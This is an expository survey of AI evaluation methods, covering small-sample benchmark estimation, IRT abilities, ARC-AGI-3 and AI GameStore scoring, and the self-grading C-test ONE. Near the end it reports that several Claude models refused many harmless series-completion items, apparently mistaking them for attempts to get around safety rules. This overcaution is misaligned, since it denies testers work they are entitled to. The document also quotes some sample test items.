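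Part of this dependence is harmless. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, and testers often set it at the average ability of the systems in the table. Zhuang and colleagues explain that an ability of 1.6 then means 1.6 standard deviations above that average. The same model would get a lower number if the other systems were stronger, but a tester can convert between the two scales if some items or systems were measured on both.

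The problem is more serious if the items' order of difficulty changes from one group of models to another. Suppose one question asks for the product of two eight-digit numbers and another for the date of an obscure battle. The multiplication is probably harder for models that have no calculator, while the battle is harder for small models that have one. No single pair of difficulties describes both groups. Adding more models to the table would make the estimates more precise, but they would still be averages over the mixture of models that the tester happened to include.

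The table may also contain too little information. If every system in it fails a question, the tester can't tell whether the next generation of models will solve it or whether its answer key is wrong. The C-test avoided these problems by calculating difficulty from the item itself, but nobody has a comparable calculation for a medical exam.

### How few questions are enough

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues reported in *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) that 100 selected questions could be used to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with roughly 14,000 questions on many subjects, with an average error of under 2 percentage points. A tester would need about 330 random questions to match that accuracy for a model that scores 70 per cent.

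One method groups questions by how earlier models did on them. If the models that solve one question nearly always solve another, a tester can run just one of the two questions. But a fixed, published list of 100 questions has the same weakness as the n heaviest tasks, because a developer can raise the estimated score by training on those questions alone.

In a broader comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results for at least 84 models on each. They randomly chose three quarters of the models as source models, whose results the methods could learn from. The methods then estimated the scores of the remaining models from 50 questions each.

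Averaging the results on 50 random questions missed the true score by 4.8 points on average. Another method also used 50 random questions but predicted the full score from the pattern of right and wrong answers, using a formula (a regression) fitted to the source models. Its average error was 2.9 points. Trying 10,000 random sets of questions and keeping the most promising one reduced this error only to 2.7 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of questions matters much less than how the tester uses the answers.

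They also state that no method beats a random sample of twice the size. Their averages do not support this for similar models, since the mean score on 100 random questions was off by 3.3 points, more than the regression was with 50.

These figures also treat each question as having one fixed wording. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) points out that models are sensitive to rephrasing, while a benchmark usually contains a single, handwritten version of each question. If the tester cares about how a model answers a question in any natural wording, even a complete run of the benchmark covers only a sample of those wordings.

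Similarly, a model that succeeds in all five attempts at a question may still fail one of the next sixty. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) estimates how success rates vary across all the questions and uses this to predict results over many attempts. On 3,600 science questions with five attempts each, its average error for two measures over 60 attempts was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7 from treating each observed success rate as exact. A tester who wants to measure reliability therefore needs some repeated attempts as well as new questions.

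### When the new model is stronger

Developers mostly want to test models that are better than existing ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment with the weakest half of the models as sources and the best 30 per cent as the models to test.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
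|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 samples with regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Item response theory with clustering | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample with AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The figures are average errors in percentage points. The regression was among the best methods for models similar to the earlier ones, but its error was 13.6 points for stronger models, and quadrupling the number of questions barely reduced it. This error is a bias, because the formula describes how weak models' answers relate to their scores. The mean of a random sample doesn't use data from earlier models, so its error is about the same in both experiments.

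The exception is augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which Zhang and colleagues adapted from other areas of statistics. It starts with the mean of the random sample and corrects it if the sample seems too easy or too hard. For each new model, a regression predicts the result on a question from the source models' results on that question. The estimate is

sample mean + (N − n)/N · (mean prediction for the other questions − mean prediction for the sample),

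where n is the number of questions in the sample and N is the number in the benchmark.

Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of 50 questions from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts 78 per cent for those 50 and 72 per cent for the rest, which suggests that the sample was easy. The correction is 0.95 × (72 − 78) = −5.7 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 74.3 per cent. If the regression has learned nothing and makes the same prediction for every question, the correction is zero and the estimate remains the sample mean.

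AIPW beat the sample mean on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the new models were stronger, but it reduced the error by only 12.6 per cent with 50 questions and 2.3 per cent with 200. It also works less well the more a model's pattern of answers differs from those of the source models.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found the same pattern on seven datasets. When the tested models were the best 30 per cent, every method that relied on source models, except AIPW, did worse than the random-sample mean. When the tested models were similar to the source models, AIPW and the random-sample mean did much worse than the other methods.

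Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAME*, set out to overturn the scepticism about choosing questions. Their method proceeds in four steps:

1. Put questions in the same group if every earlier model had the same result on them.
2. For each group, start from the earlier models' average result, and assume that the new model will do similarly on groups with similar patterns.
3. Ask the question that should most reduce the uncertainty about the overall score, and update the estimates for all groups.
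4. Stop when the estimate has settled and its 95 per cent interval is narrower than a limit that the tester has set.

The method chooses questions only when nearly every question has its own pattern of results from earlier models. With three earlier models and right-or-wrong scoring, only eight patterns are possible, so most questions share a pattern with others and the method draws questions at random. Using more earlier models makes the patterns more distinct, as does replacing right-or-wrong scores with the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer.

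Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested the ten best models on each benchmark, using only clearly weaker ones as references. The table gives some of their results. The error measure covers all sample sizes and gives more weight to errors in large samples, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Benchmark and scoring | Random questions, plain mean | Random questions, Bayesian estimate | Chosen questions, Bayesian estimate |
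|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science), right or wrong | 81.7 | 72.7 | 68.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects), right or wrong | 44.9 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, probabilities | 40.8 | 31.1 | 26.8 |
| BBH (reasoning), probabilities | 47.1 | 35.6 | 29.8 |

Other estimates can therefore be more accurate than the plain mean even for stronger models, and choosing questions can add to the gain. But in all 12 comparisons with stronger models, the Bayesian estimate contributed more to the gain than the choice of questions did. With right-or-wrong scoring, the method reverted to drawing questions at random for four of the six benchmarks.

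The results also confirm much of what Zhang and colleagues found. The regression on a random sample and the item response models did worse than the plain mean in all 12 comparisons, while a Bayesian version of AIPW did better in all of them. The two teams disagree more about whether the remaining gains are worth having than about which older methods fail. The error measure combines all sample sizes, so a tester with 50 questions cannot tell from it how large a gain to expect.

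Scoring by probability also changes what the tester is estimating. A model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong answers 0.2 has an accuracy of 100 per cent, but its average probability for the correct answer is 0.4. The smaller errors in the last two rows are errors in estimating this average, not the usual benchmark score.

Researchers are still trying to reduce the number of questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) tests a method with as few as one or eight questions per model and task. The method can learn from earlier models' stored answers even if those models did not all answer the same questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts scores on whole benchmarks and treats disagreement between several predictors as a sign that a prediction may be unreliable.

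### Joining benchmarks into one scale

The research group Epoch AI also treats whole benchmarks as items. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, so that the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A computer finds the values that best fit a large table of published scores. Most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, but models tested on several connect the scales. Zhuang and colleagues similarly explain that shared questions or test-takers let researchers align the ability scales of different benchmarks.

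For example, suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1, and an older model scores 90 per cent on the easy one and 20 per cent on the hard one. Its capability is 2.2 above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1.4 below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 3.6 apart. A new model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50 per cent. Its capability therefore equals the hard benchmark's difficulty, and the formula predicts a score of about 97 per cent on the easy one.

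This lets us use the index to compare models from different years, even if the old benchmarks are now too easy and the new ones would have been impossible for earlier models. The comparison depends on the models in between, and on the assumption that one number describes a model's performance on everything. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at law may get the same index as one with the opposite profile. The index also depends on which benchmarks are in the table. Adding ten programming benchmarks would give programming more weight, much as adding programming questions would in an ordinary average.

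### Whether a fitted ability is still the benchmark score

An adaptive test estimates an AI model's ability and uses it to predict the benchmark score. The predicted score estimates the original weighted average, although it may be biased if the item response model is wrong. Ability is a different quantity from that average. Jo and Wilson note that two AI models with the same accuracy can have different abilities if they fail on items with different discrimination.

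A benchmark might have two questions, both of difficulty 0 and impossible to guess, with discriminations of 2 and 0.5. If model A solves only the first question and model B only the second, both score 50 per cent, but the abilities that best fit their answers are about 0.86 for A and −0.86 for B.

The difference arises because, without guessing, the fitted ability depends on the sum of the discriminations of the solved items, which is 2 for A and 0.5 for B. The benchmark weights all items equally, but fitting an ability weights them in proportion to their discriminations, which are estimated from the earlier models' results. If all items have the same discrimination, abilities rank models in the same order as their scores on a full run.

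The new weights may be an improvement, since a question with a wrong answer key should count less than a good one and equal weights are often just a convention. But discrimination measures how well a question separates the models in the table, not how much the question matters. In a medical benchmark, a question that tests for a rare but dangerous error may have little to do with general ability, and would then have little influence on the fitted ability. A tester who wants to know how often the model makes that error needs the original weights. AIPW or a plain random sample estimates the average under those weights.

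## Games made by people as the task class

A benchmark score is an average over whatever questions its makers collected. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) return to an infinite class of tasks. Their class contains every game that people could design for other people to play, whereas earlier infinite classes were defined by what a computer can run. Hernández-Orallo, who presented the C-test 28 years earlier, is a co-author.

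### The Multiverse of Human Games

A human game is one that people make on purpose and that at least some people can learn and enjoy. Chess and hide-and-seek qualify, and so do games that nobody has invented yet. Ying and colleagues use the name **Multiverse of Human Games** for both the set M of all conceivable human games and a weighting over them, in which each game μ has weight p(μ), the probability that people create it and spread it.

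Proponents of using games made by people object that a universal distribution, such as the one in Legg and Hutter's weighted sum over all computable environments, puts most of its weight on games nobody would bother to make or play. One example is the AIQ programs that give random rewards whatever the player does.

The positive case for games starts from the role of play in learning, in humans and other animals. Ying and colleagues argue that people design games to prepare themselves for a changing world. Strategy games simulate conflict, for example, and role-playing games simulate much of social interaction. If so, human games would together form a kind of curriculum, and an agent that excelled at all of them would have the abilities that people need. Ying and colleagues also cite research linking game playing to better spatial reasoning, attention and executive functions (the abilities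 people use to plan and control what they do).

This evidence shows that games exercise some important abilities, but not that they exercise all. A game has to be enjoyable, and people need intelligence for many tasks that aren't enjoyable, such as checking a contract. Even a class of games that covered every ability could weight them oddly, because games spread when they amuse people.

The weighting also has no formula comparable to 2^(−K). A tester can only estimate it from existing games, and it changes with fashion, so a puzzle that is popular in 2026 may have little weight ten years later.

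### From 8,000 chart entries to 100 games

Commercial games are hard to use directly in a test because they are under copyright and run on many different systems, companies keep their players' data private, and language models are too slow for real-time play. A model may also have learned about a well-known game in training. Ying and colleagues therefore built the AI GameStore, a collection of simplified copies of these games.

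The selection began with the top 100 games in each of five categories of Apple's App Store (action, adventure, casual, puzzle and board) in 15 countries, which makes 7,500 entries, plus the top 500 games by independent developers on Steam. Starting from these two online shops excluded sports, playground games and anything played around a table. Strategy and role-playing games have their own App Store categories, so they had little chance of being included except through Steam.

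The 7,500 entries are chart positions, and a game that is popular in several countries fills several of them. If the team drew from the entries without removing duplicates, a game that charted in 15 countries would be 15 times as likely to be drawn as a game that charted in one. This is roughly what the Multiverse weighting requires. But each country has 500 positions regardless of its population, so Saudi Arabia has the same weight as India.

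The next filter kept only games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. This removed badly made games, but also new games and games with a small, devoted audience, even though the class includes any game that some people enjoy.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, then scored the remaining games on how well they would convert. A suitable game can be played in a few minutes, can run in JavaScript, measures performance with a number, and needs little special knowledge. These criteria exclude long campaigns, games in which people build or explore without keeping score, and poker, which Ying and colleagues give as an example of a game that needs too much special knowledge. After these filters, 100 games remained.

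A collection of two-minute games leaves out long games, so it cannot reveal at least one weakness of recent models. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that in July 2026 there was little evidence that AI systems learned from experience when they repeatedly played *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game. A collection of two-minute games also cannot show when a later model has overcome this weakness.

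Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a new version of each game from a description and fixed bugs found through automated play. A co-author then played the game and typed in complaints, and the model revised the code, 4.7 times per game on average. The whole process took about half an hour per game. The new versions use only a keyboard, can be paused at any moment, and have a score and several levels of rising difficulty. Nobody in the experiment played with or against another person, so social games are represented only as far as a program can simulate the other players.

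The copies seem faithful. People who compared video clips rated the similarity in mechanics between a copy and its source at 85.6 on average, against 16.8 for a copy and an unrelated game. Most of the loss in sampling comes from choosing the games rather than copying them.

Three annotators rated how much each finished game demands of seven abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Ability | Average demand, all 100 games | Average demand, 10 public games |
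|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 2.23 | 2.40 |
| Coordination and timing | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| Physical reasoning | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Planning | 0.95 | 2.20 |
| Working out hidden rules | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Social reasoning | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.20 | 0.60 |

An average of 0.20 for memory means that the ratings of all 100 games add up to about 20. If the ratings are whole numbers, at most 20 games require any memory, and at most ten reach level 2, where a player has to remember several things for a few seconds, as in a card-matching game. Ying and colleagues list memory among the abilities on which the models did worst, but they base this finding on few games. They rated only the finished games, so it is unclear whether the filters or popular taste explain the low demands on memory and social reasoning.

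The paper describes its ten public games as a faithful sample of the rest. This seems fair for average scores, but the public games require more than twice as much planning as the full set, so a developer who practises on them would get a somewhat distorted picture of the hidden games.

### 106 people and seven models

Ying and colleagues recruited 106 people online. Each played ten randomly assigned games for 120 seconds per game, so the human reference for a game comes from ten or eleven people on average.

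The seven models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and Meta, played every game three times. None of them can react in real time, so the software paused the game after every second of play. It then sent the model recent screenshots and the model's own notes, and requested the keys to press in each 0.2-second slice of the next second. After 120 requests, the model had also played for two minutes of game time, although this took many models at least 20 minutes.

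The best model, GPT-5.2, reached 8.5 per cent of the human median. An appendix gives 8.26 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.9 to 11.3. Qwen-3-VL-32B came last with 4.7 per cent. The differences among the top six models were not significant.

A player that commits to a full second of key presses can't dodge something that appears halfway through, which could explain the low scores. To check, Ying and colleagues looked separately at games that need little coordination, such as puzzles and turn-based strategy games. The models scored about the same on these games as they did overall, so slow reactions are probably not the main cause.

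### What the floor and the geometric mean do

Games keep score in different ways, so Ying and colleagues set the human median in each game to 100. A model with half the median score gets 50. They raise anything below 1 to 1, lower anything above 10,000 to 10,000, and take the geometric mean:

score = (s₁ · s₂ · … · s₁₀₀)^(1/100).

If a model scores 100 (the human median) on half of the games and 1 (no progress) on the other half, its arithmetic mean score is 50.5, but its geometric mean is √(100 × 1) = 10.

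The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the results R and then converts that average back. It still gives each of the 100 games the same weight, but rising from 1 to 10 per cent of the human level in a game now counts as much as rising from 10 to 100 per cent.

The geometric mean is a good choice because video game scores can be extremely lopsided. An agent that scored 10,000 on one game and 1 on each of the other 99 would have an ordinary mean of 101, slightly above the human level, but a geometric mean of 1.1.

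The drawback is that the score depends heavily on the floor. The models stayed below 1 per cent of the human median on 30 to 40 per cent of the games, and where they made progress they mostly reached 10 to 30 per cent. An invented model that follows this pattern might get 25 on 65 games and nothing on the other 35:

| Lowest result allowed | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 14.2 |

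Each game's score needs a floor, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. But the games don't determine what the floor should be. With a floor of 1, the invented model scores about as well as GPT-5.2 did, although it reaches a quarter of the human level on most games. Ying and colleagues write in their abstract that the best models scored less than 10 per cent of the human average on most games, but this does not follow from a geometric mean below 10.

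A score of 100 also doesn't represent a typical person, because it combines the median result on each game and few people are average at everything. Someone who matched the median on nine games but scored 1 on the tenth would have a geometric mean of 63.

### Chollet's case for a human reference

The seven models date from 2025, and later models have outperformed them. More recent results exist for ARC-AGI-3, a collection of interactive games that designers make by hand and test on people. ARC-AGI-3 grew out of Chollet's (2019) argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* against measuring skill alone.

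A developer can raise a system's skill at a given task to almost any level by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. High skill therefore doesn't show how the system would handle a task that its developers had not prepared for. A person needs general intelligence to learn to play chess well, but a chess program may be able to do nothing else. Sanghi and Dowe's program had shown that a system can also do well on IQ tests without general intelligence.

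Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, taking into account the system's prior knowledge and experience, the range of tasks, and how far new tasks differ from what the system has met. To compare a machine with people, a tester has to know what knowledge each starts with. Chollet argues that people are born with some knowledge, and that the test should assume roughly that knowledge and nothing more. The first Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles on coloured grids, assumes only such core knowledge, for example that objects persist and can be counted.

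The same argument raises a problem for the AI GameStore, which aims to compare machines with people who have the same experience or resources. The participants and the models each had two minutes of play, but that does not make their experience equal. The participants were 39 years old on average, and many had probably played similar games for years, while a model may have read thousands of pages of game guides.

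### How ARC-AGI-3 chooses and scores its games

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, write that the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but no explanation of the rules or the goal. According to *Schema* (2026), ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 are for evaluations by the organisers and 55 are for a competition. The public games have 183 levels in total, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones into harder puzzles.

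ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, adjusts the games' difficulty in trials with people, who can solve every game. It also follows a rule, described in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), that tasks should be easy for humans and hard for AI, so the choice of tasks depends on the AI systems available at the time. Suppose people can solve all of 100 candidate games and a model can solve 90. If a designer keeps only the ten it fails, the model scores zero on the test. A low score at launch is therefore partly a result of the selection, and is weak evidence of how the model would do on an ordinary sample of games. The bias is weaker for later models, because designers did not choose the games to be hard for them.

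The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores an agent on each level by dividing a human baseline, the number of actions that people needed on their first attempt, by the number the agent needed, and squaring the result. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 200 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more within a game, and all games count equally.

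Squaring, like the geometric mean, makes a gap look wide. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 per cent in July 2026. An agent that finished every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would get the same score, although most people would say it could play the games.

### From half a per cent to 100 per cent

The best verified score was 0.51 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 in September and 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 in November. The results depend a great deal on the harness, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out its actions:

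| Model | Standard harness | Best listed result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other three figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that the foundation released on 4 December. In the standard harness, a model carries over only the notes it saves. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the first column and GPT-6.2 Astra in the second, so their ranking depends on the harness.

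Older models also gained much from better software. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6's score. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent by placing it inside a larger agent system. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reached 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard with an openly available model running on a single graphics card without internet access.

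Zeng and colleagues got one of the highest scores, 99 per cent on the public games. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. But they also used a second model to rerun every game that had scored below 80, and kept the better result. This raises the expected score even if the second model is no stronger than the first.

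In the AI GameStore, as in the other tests, the agent π is the model together with its harness. The models had only a notepad and recent screenshots to help them remember a game, so the 8.5 per cent may partly reflect the harness.

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not predict a human-level score on the AI GameStore. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned the ARC-AGI-3 games into logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them. This method suits small turn-based worlds well, but it may be less suited to games of timing and falling objects, which make up a good part of the AI GameStore.

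### The price of a human reference

Neither collection is universal in the sense Hernández-Orallo and Dowe meant in 2010, when they wanted one test for people, animals and machines. A dolphin could not play the games because it cannot press the keys. A machine would get no credit for excelling at tasks no person had ever thought of, and an agent with abilities as broad as ours but in other areas would look unintelligent.

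The universal weightings are not neutral either, because they depend on the choice of reference machine. How often people make and play a certain kind of game is at least a question of fact, even if it is hard to measure. Scoring against humans also puts the results on a common scale, because 100 is the median player's score in every game, whereas a unit of reward may not mean the same thing in two random programs. Ying and colleagues claim to measure human-like general intelligence, so their test does not need to suit other species.

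This is persuasive for a tester who wants to know how close a machine is to people. But it defends the Multiverse better than it defends the two tests, because neither test takes its weights from what people play. The AI GameStore counts its 100 remaining games equally, however many players each has. ARC-AGI-3's designers decide which games exist and how much the later levels count. Both tests use data from people to scale the results R, but the testers still choose the weights p. Ying and colleagues could come closer to their own definition by weighting each game by its popularity and correcting for its chance of selection, though this would still leave out poker, which had no chance of being selected.

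A human reference also limits the range of ability a test can measure. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels of ARC-AGI-3, so a stronger system could hardly score higher. The AI GameStore allows scores of up to 100 times the human median, but only in games that people find playable. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that its tasks will require new ideas instead of applying known ones.

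## Test items generated and graded with language models

The best models solved ARC-AGI-3 within a year, so testers need harder questions. These are hard to write, because the writer has to know the answers, and their difficulty is hard to rate while every model fails them. In October 2026 Hernández-Orallo published C-test ONE, a successor to the letter-series test of 1998. Like the earlier test, it derives difficulty from the items themselves, so a tester can rate an item's difficulty before any person or machine has solved it.

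C-test ONE uses inverse problems, in which the examiner has the easy task of following a rule and the examinee has the hard task of finding the rule from its results. A weak examiner can therefore set problems for a much stronger examinee. *Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some support from mathematics. Three models checked the steps of their own solutions, and they consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. The examiner in C-test ONE has an easier job, since following a rule doesn't involve finding flaws in an argument.

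### Human knowledge as the reference machine

A series based on the months would have needed a program that spelled out all twelve names on the tiny computer of the 1998 test. In C-test ONE, the reference machine is a language model and the programs are short texts, usually in English. "The months of the year" is enough of a program there, because the model can produce the list from that phrase.

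The cost of a text depends on how predictable it is. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability P, and the token costs −log₂ P bits, so one with a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits. Write v for the visible terms of a series and d for a description, which may be a full rule or just a hint. The cost c(d | v) is the total for the tokens in d when the model has already read v. The difficulty of the item is

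h = min [ c(d | v) + log₂ τ(d, v) ], taken over the descriptions d that lead the reference machine to the hidden terms.

Here τ is the number of tokens the machine generates, including its reasoning. The formula is a conditional version of Levin's Kt, because information already in the visible terms adds nothing to the description length.

In one of Hernández-Orallo's illustrations, the visible terms are Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro. The rule is to go clockwise round the Mediterranean, so Albania, Greece and Turkey come next. If the reference machine needs the 20-bit hint "Mediterranean coast" and then generates 1,024 tokens, the difficulty is 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30 bits. The hint can leave out the starting point and the direction because the visible terms show both. If the machine can continue the series without a hint, the difficulty is only 10 bits.

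Naming the countries is a retrieval, because the solver has to remember them. Taking every second country or reversing the names would be a transformation. Hernández-Orallo relates retrieval and transformation to what psychologists call crystallised and fluid intelligence, and uses the distinction to plan a varied set of items.

### One item from theme to test

A language model called the composer, Gemini 3.6 Flash, first proposes themes of two to five words. For one item, the theme was "months of the year", and the composer was asked for a rule with one retrieval and three transformations. Its rule was to take the name of the nth month, reverse it, keep the first three letters and append n, which gives yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5 and so on.

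In the next step, validation, the same model follows the rule in a separate conversation without seeing the original sequence. At least two of three runs must reproduce that sequence, and the same must happen in a second set of runs. The months sequence passed on all 71 terms.

The item also has to be unquestionable, as in the original C-test. The composer restates the rule in several ways, and the version that takes the fewest bits sets the standard. For the months item, that version took 128.3 bits on Qwen3-14B, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters that served as the main reference machine. The composer then writes rival rules, which fit the visible terms but continue differently. One rival kept the whole name for months of fewer than five letters, giving enuj6 for June instead of enu6. The software adds mechanical rivals, such as repeating the visible terms forever.

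A rival disqualifies the item if it is at most 20.6 bits longer than the rule. This margin is the length of the shortest exception clause, as measured with Qwen3-14B, so adding "except for the next term" is not enough to create a valid rival. The limit for the months was 148.9 bits and the shortest rival took 159.5, so five visible terms were enough. For other items the software has to reveal more terms, up to 60. It calculates all these lengths without including the visible terms in the model's input. If they were included, copying the series would take almost no bits, and every item would have a short rival.

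*BeyondBench* (2025) gives a stronger guarantee for puzzles such as Sudoku, because a solver can list every valid solution and confirm that there is only one. A series always has other possible continuations, and the tester can only show that the ones someone has thought of are more complex than the official answer. One item that passed this check began "1 mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb". The official answer returned to "mary", but the models continued the nursery rhyme.

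The last filter, certification, provides the difficulty value. The reference machine sees the visible terms and tries out descriptions until one of them leads it to as many as 20 further terms. For the months, Qwen3-14B tried these:

| Description | Cost in bits | Tokens generated | Correct terms out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |
| nth month | 38.4 | 6,000 | 4 |
| Month names reversed | 39.5 | 1,792 | 20 |
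| English month names reversed | 44.2 | 2,496 | 20 |

The difficulty is 39.5 + log₂ 1,792, or 50.3 bits. The true minimum is probably a little lower. The software had also calculated a figure of 38.0 bits for "Months reversed", but never ran it.

Twelve models then received the five terms and had to give the next five without mistakes in each of three attempts. The six strongest succeeded every time. The most common wrong answer began yra6, yra7, hcr8, which repeats the letters from the given terms with new numbers.

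Hernández-Orallo began with 151 items, of which 107 were valid. Each of three reference machines then filtered the valid items separately:

| Reference machine | Unquestionable | Certified | Hardest certified item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71 | 51 | 380 bits |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 80 | 38 | 187 bits |
| Qwen3-8B | 76 | 32 | 190 bits |

The two weaker machines accepted slightly more items as unquestionable but certified far fewer, because they often could not carry out a complicated rule even when given it. The 151 items had already passed an earlier screening, so the total losses are larger. Hernández-Orallo nevertheless estimates that producing 100 valid items, grading them with three reference machines and testing the examinees would take only about 130 hours on a single modest graphics card, plus the fees for the commercial models.

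### How well difficulty predicted success

The twelve models ranged from OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 51 items certified with Qwen3-14B, success fell steadily with difficulty:

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Success, all twelve models | Success, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
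| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The rank correlation between an item's difficulty and its success rate was −0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.87 to −0.67. Qwen3-14B had calculated the difficulties without using any results from the twelve models. Hernández-Orallo later found that three of the items, including the nursery rhyme, had a simpler reading than the intended one. Leaving them out strengthens the correlation to −0.84.

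The number of characters in the composer's original rule, a much cruder measure, does nearly as well, with a correlation of −0.68 with success on the same items. On the items certified by the other two machines, this correlation weakens to −0.41 for Qwen3-8B and −0.36 for Phi-4-reasoning, while the difficulty values reach −0.53 and −0.72. Scoring descriptions with a language model therefore improves on counting characters, most clearly with Phi-4-reasoning.

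The token-count term in Kt adds almost nothing. The main correlation is −0.78 without it, and even a million tokens would contribute only 20 bits. The experiment gives little reason to prefer Kt to plain description length, but Hernández-Orallo keeps the term because it may matter in longer, interactive tasks.

Part of the correlation also comes from trivial items. Qwen3-14B continued 15 of the 51 series with no hint, and the twelve models got 86 per cent of those right. Among items above 101 bits, difficulty had a correlation of −0.48 with the success of the six strongest models, so it orders the hard items less reliably than the whole set.

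The models' abilities, estimated from the same results, had a rank correlation of +0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index across the ten of the twelve models it lists. This is good agreement for a test with 51 items, but some scores include replies from more than one model. Several Claude models refused many items, perhaps because cryptic strings look like attempts to get around their safety rules. Hernández-Orallo therefore used versions that pass refused requests to another model, which supplied roughly two fifths of the replies counted for Claude Fable 5.1.

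### Items beyond the strongest model

Hernández-Orallo estimates each model's ability by fitting a logistic curve to its successes and failures, as in item response theory, but uses difficulties calculated in advance and gives each model its own slope. A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted probability of success is one half. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted probability is two thirds at 129 bits and one third at 190, so its ability is about 160 bits.

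Hernández-Orallo also adds 102 invented data points to the 51 real items in the fit. In each, the model succeeds on an item of zero bits. These points anchor the top of the curve, on the reasonable assumption that any working model can solve an item that requires nothing. They make little difference to the results. Without them, the models keep the same order and no model's ability changes by more than 6 bits.

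GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate is below one third for difficulties between 190 bits and 380 bits, the difficulty of the hardest certified item. Hernández-Orallo calls this range the supra-intelligence window. It contains only ten items. GPT-5.6 Sol got 27 per cent of its attempts on them right, whereas its fitted curve predicts an average of about 16 per cent. It solved two of the ten items on most attempts, and the interval for that proportion runs from 3 to 56 per cent. The data therefore don't establish that its true success rate in this range is below one third. The window is also based on models from summer 2026, and newer ones may already have narrowed it.

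Two of the ten items are probably too easy for their place on the scale. Their descriptions spell out lists that the strongest models already know, such as the days of the week. The six strongest models solved one item on 61 per cent of attempts and the other on 78 per cent. Further searching had already found simpler descriptions for both.

At the other extreme, five of the ten items were not solved by any of the twelve models on any attempt. One of these, at 303 bits, begins red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71, blue 81. The colours are those of snooker balls in order of value. Each number is found by multiplying the position in the series by the ball's value, squaring the result, summing its digits, adding the position, reversing the digits, and halving the answer if it is even. With 60 terms visible, nearly every model continued the colours correctly but got all or almost all of the numbers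 wrong.

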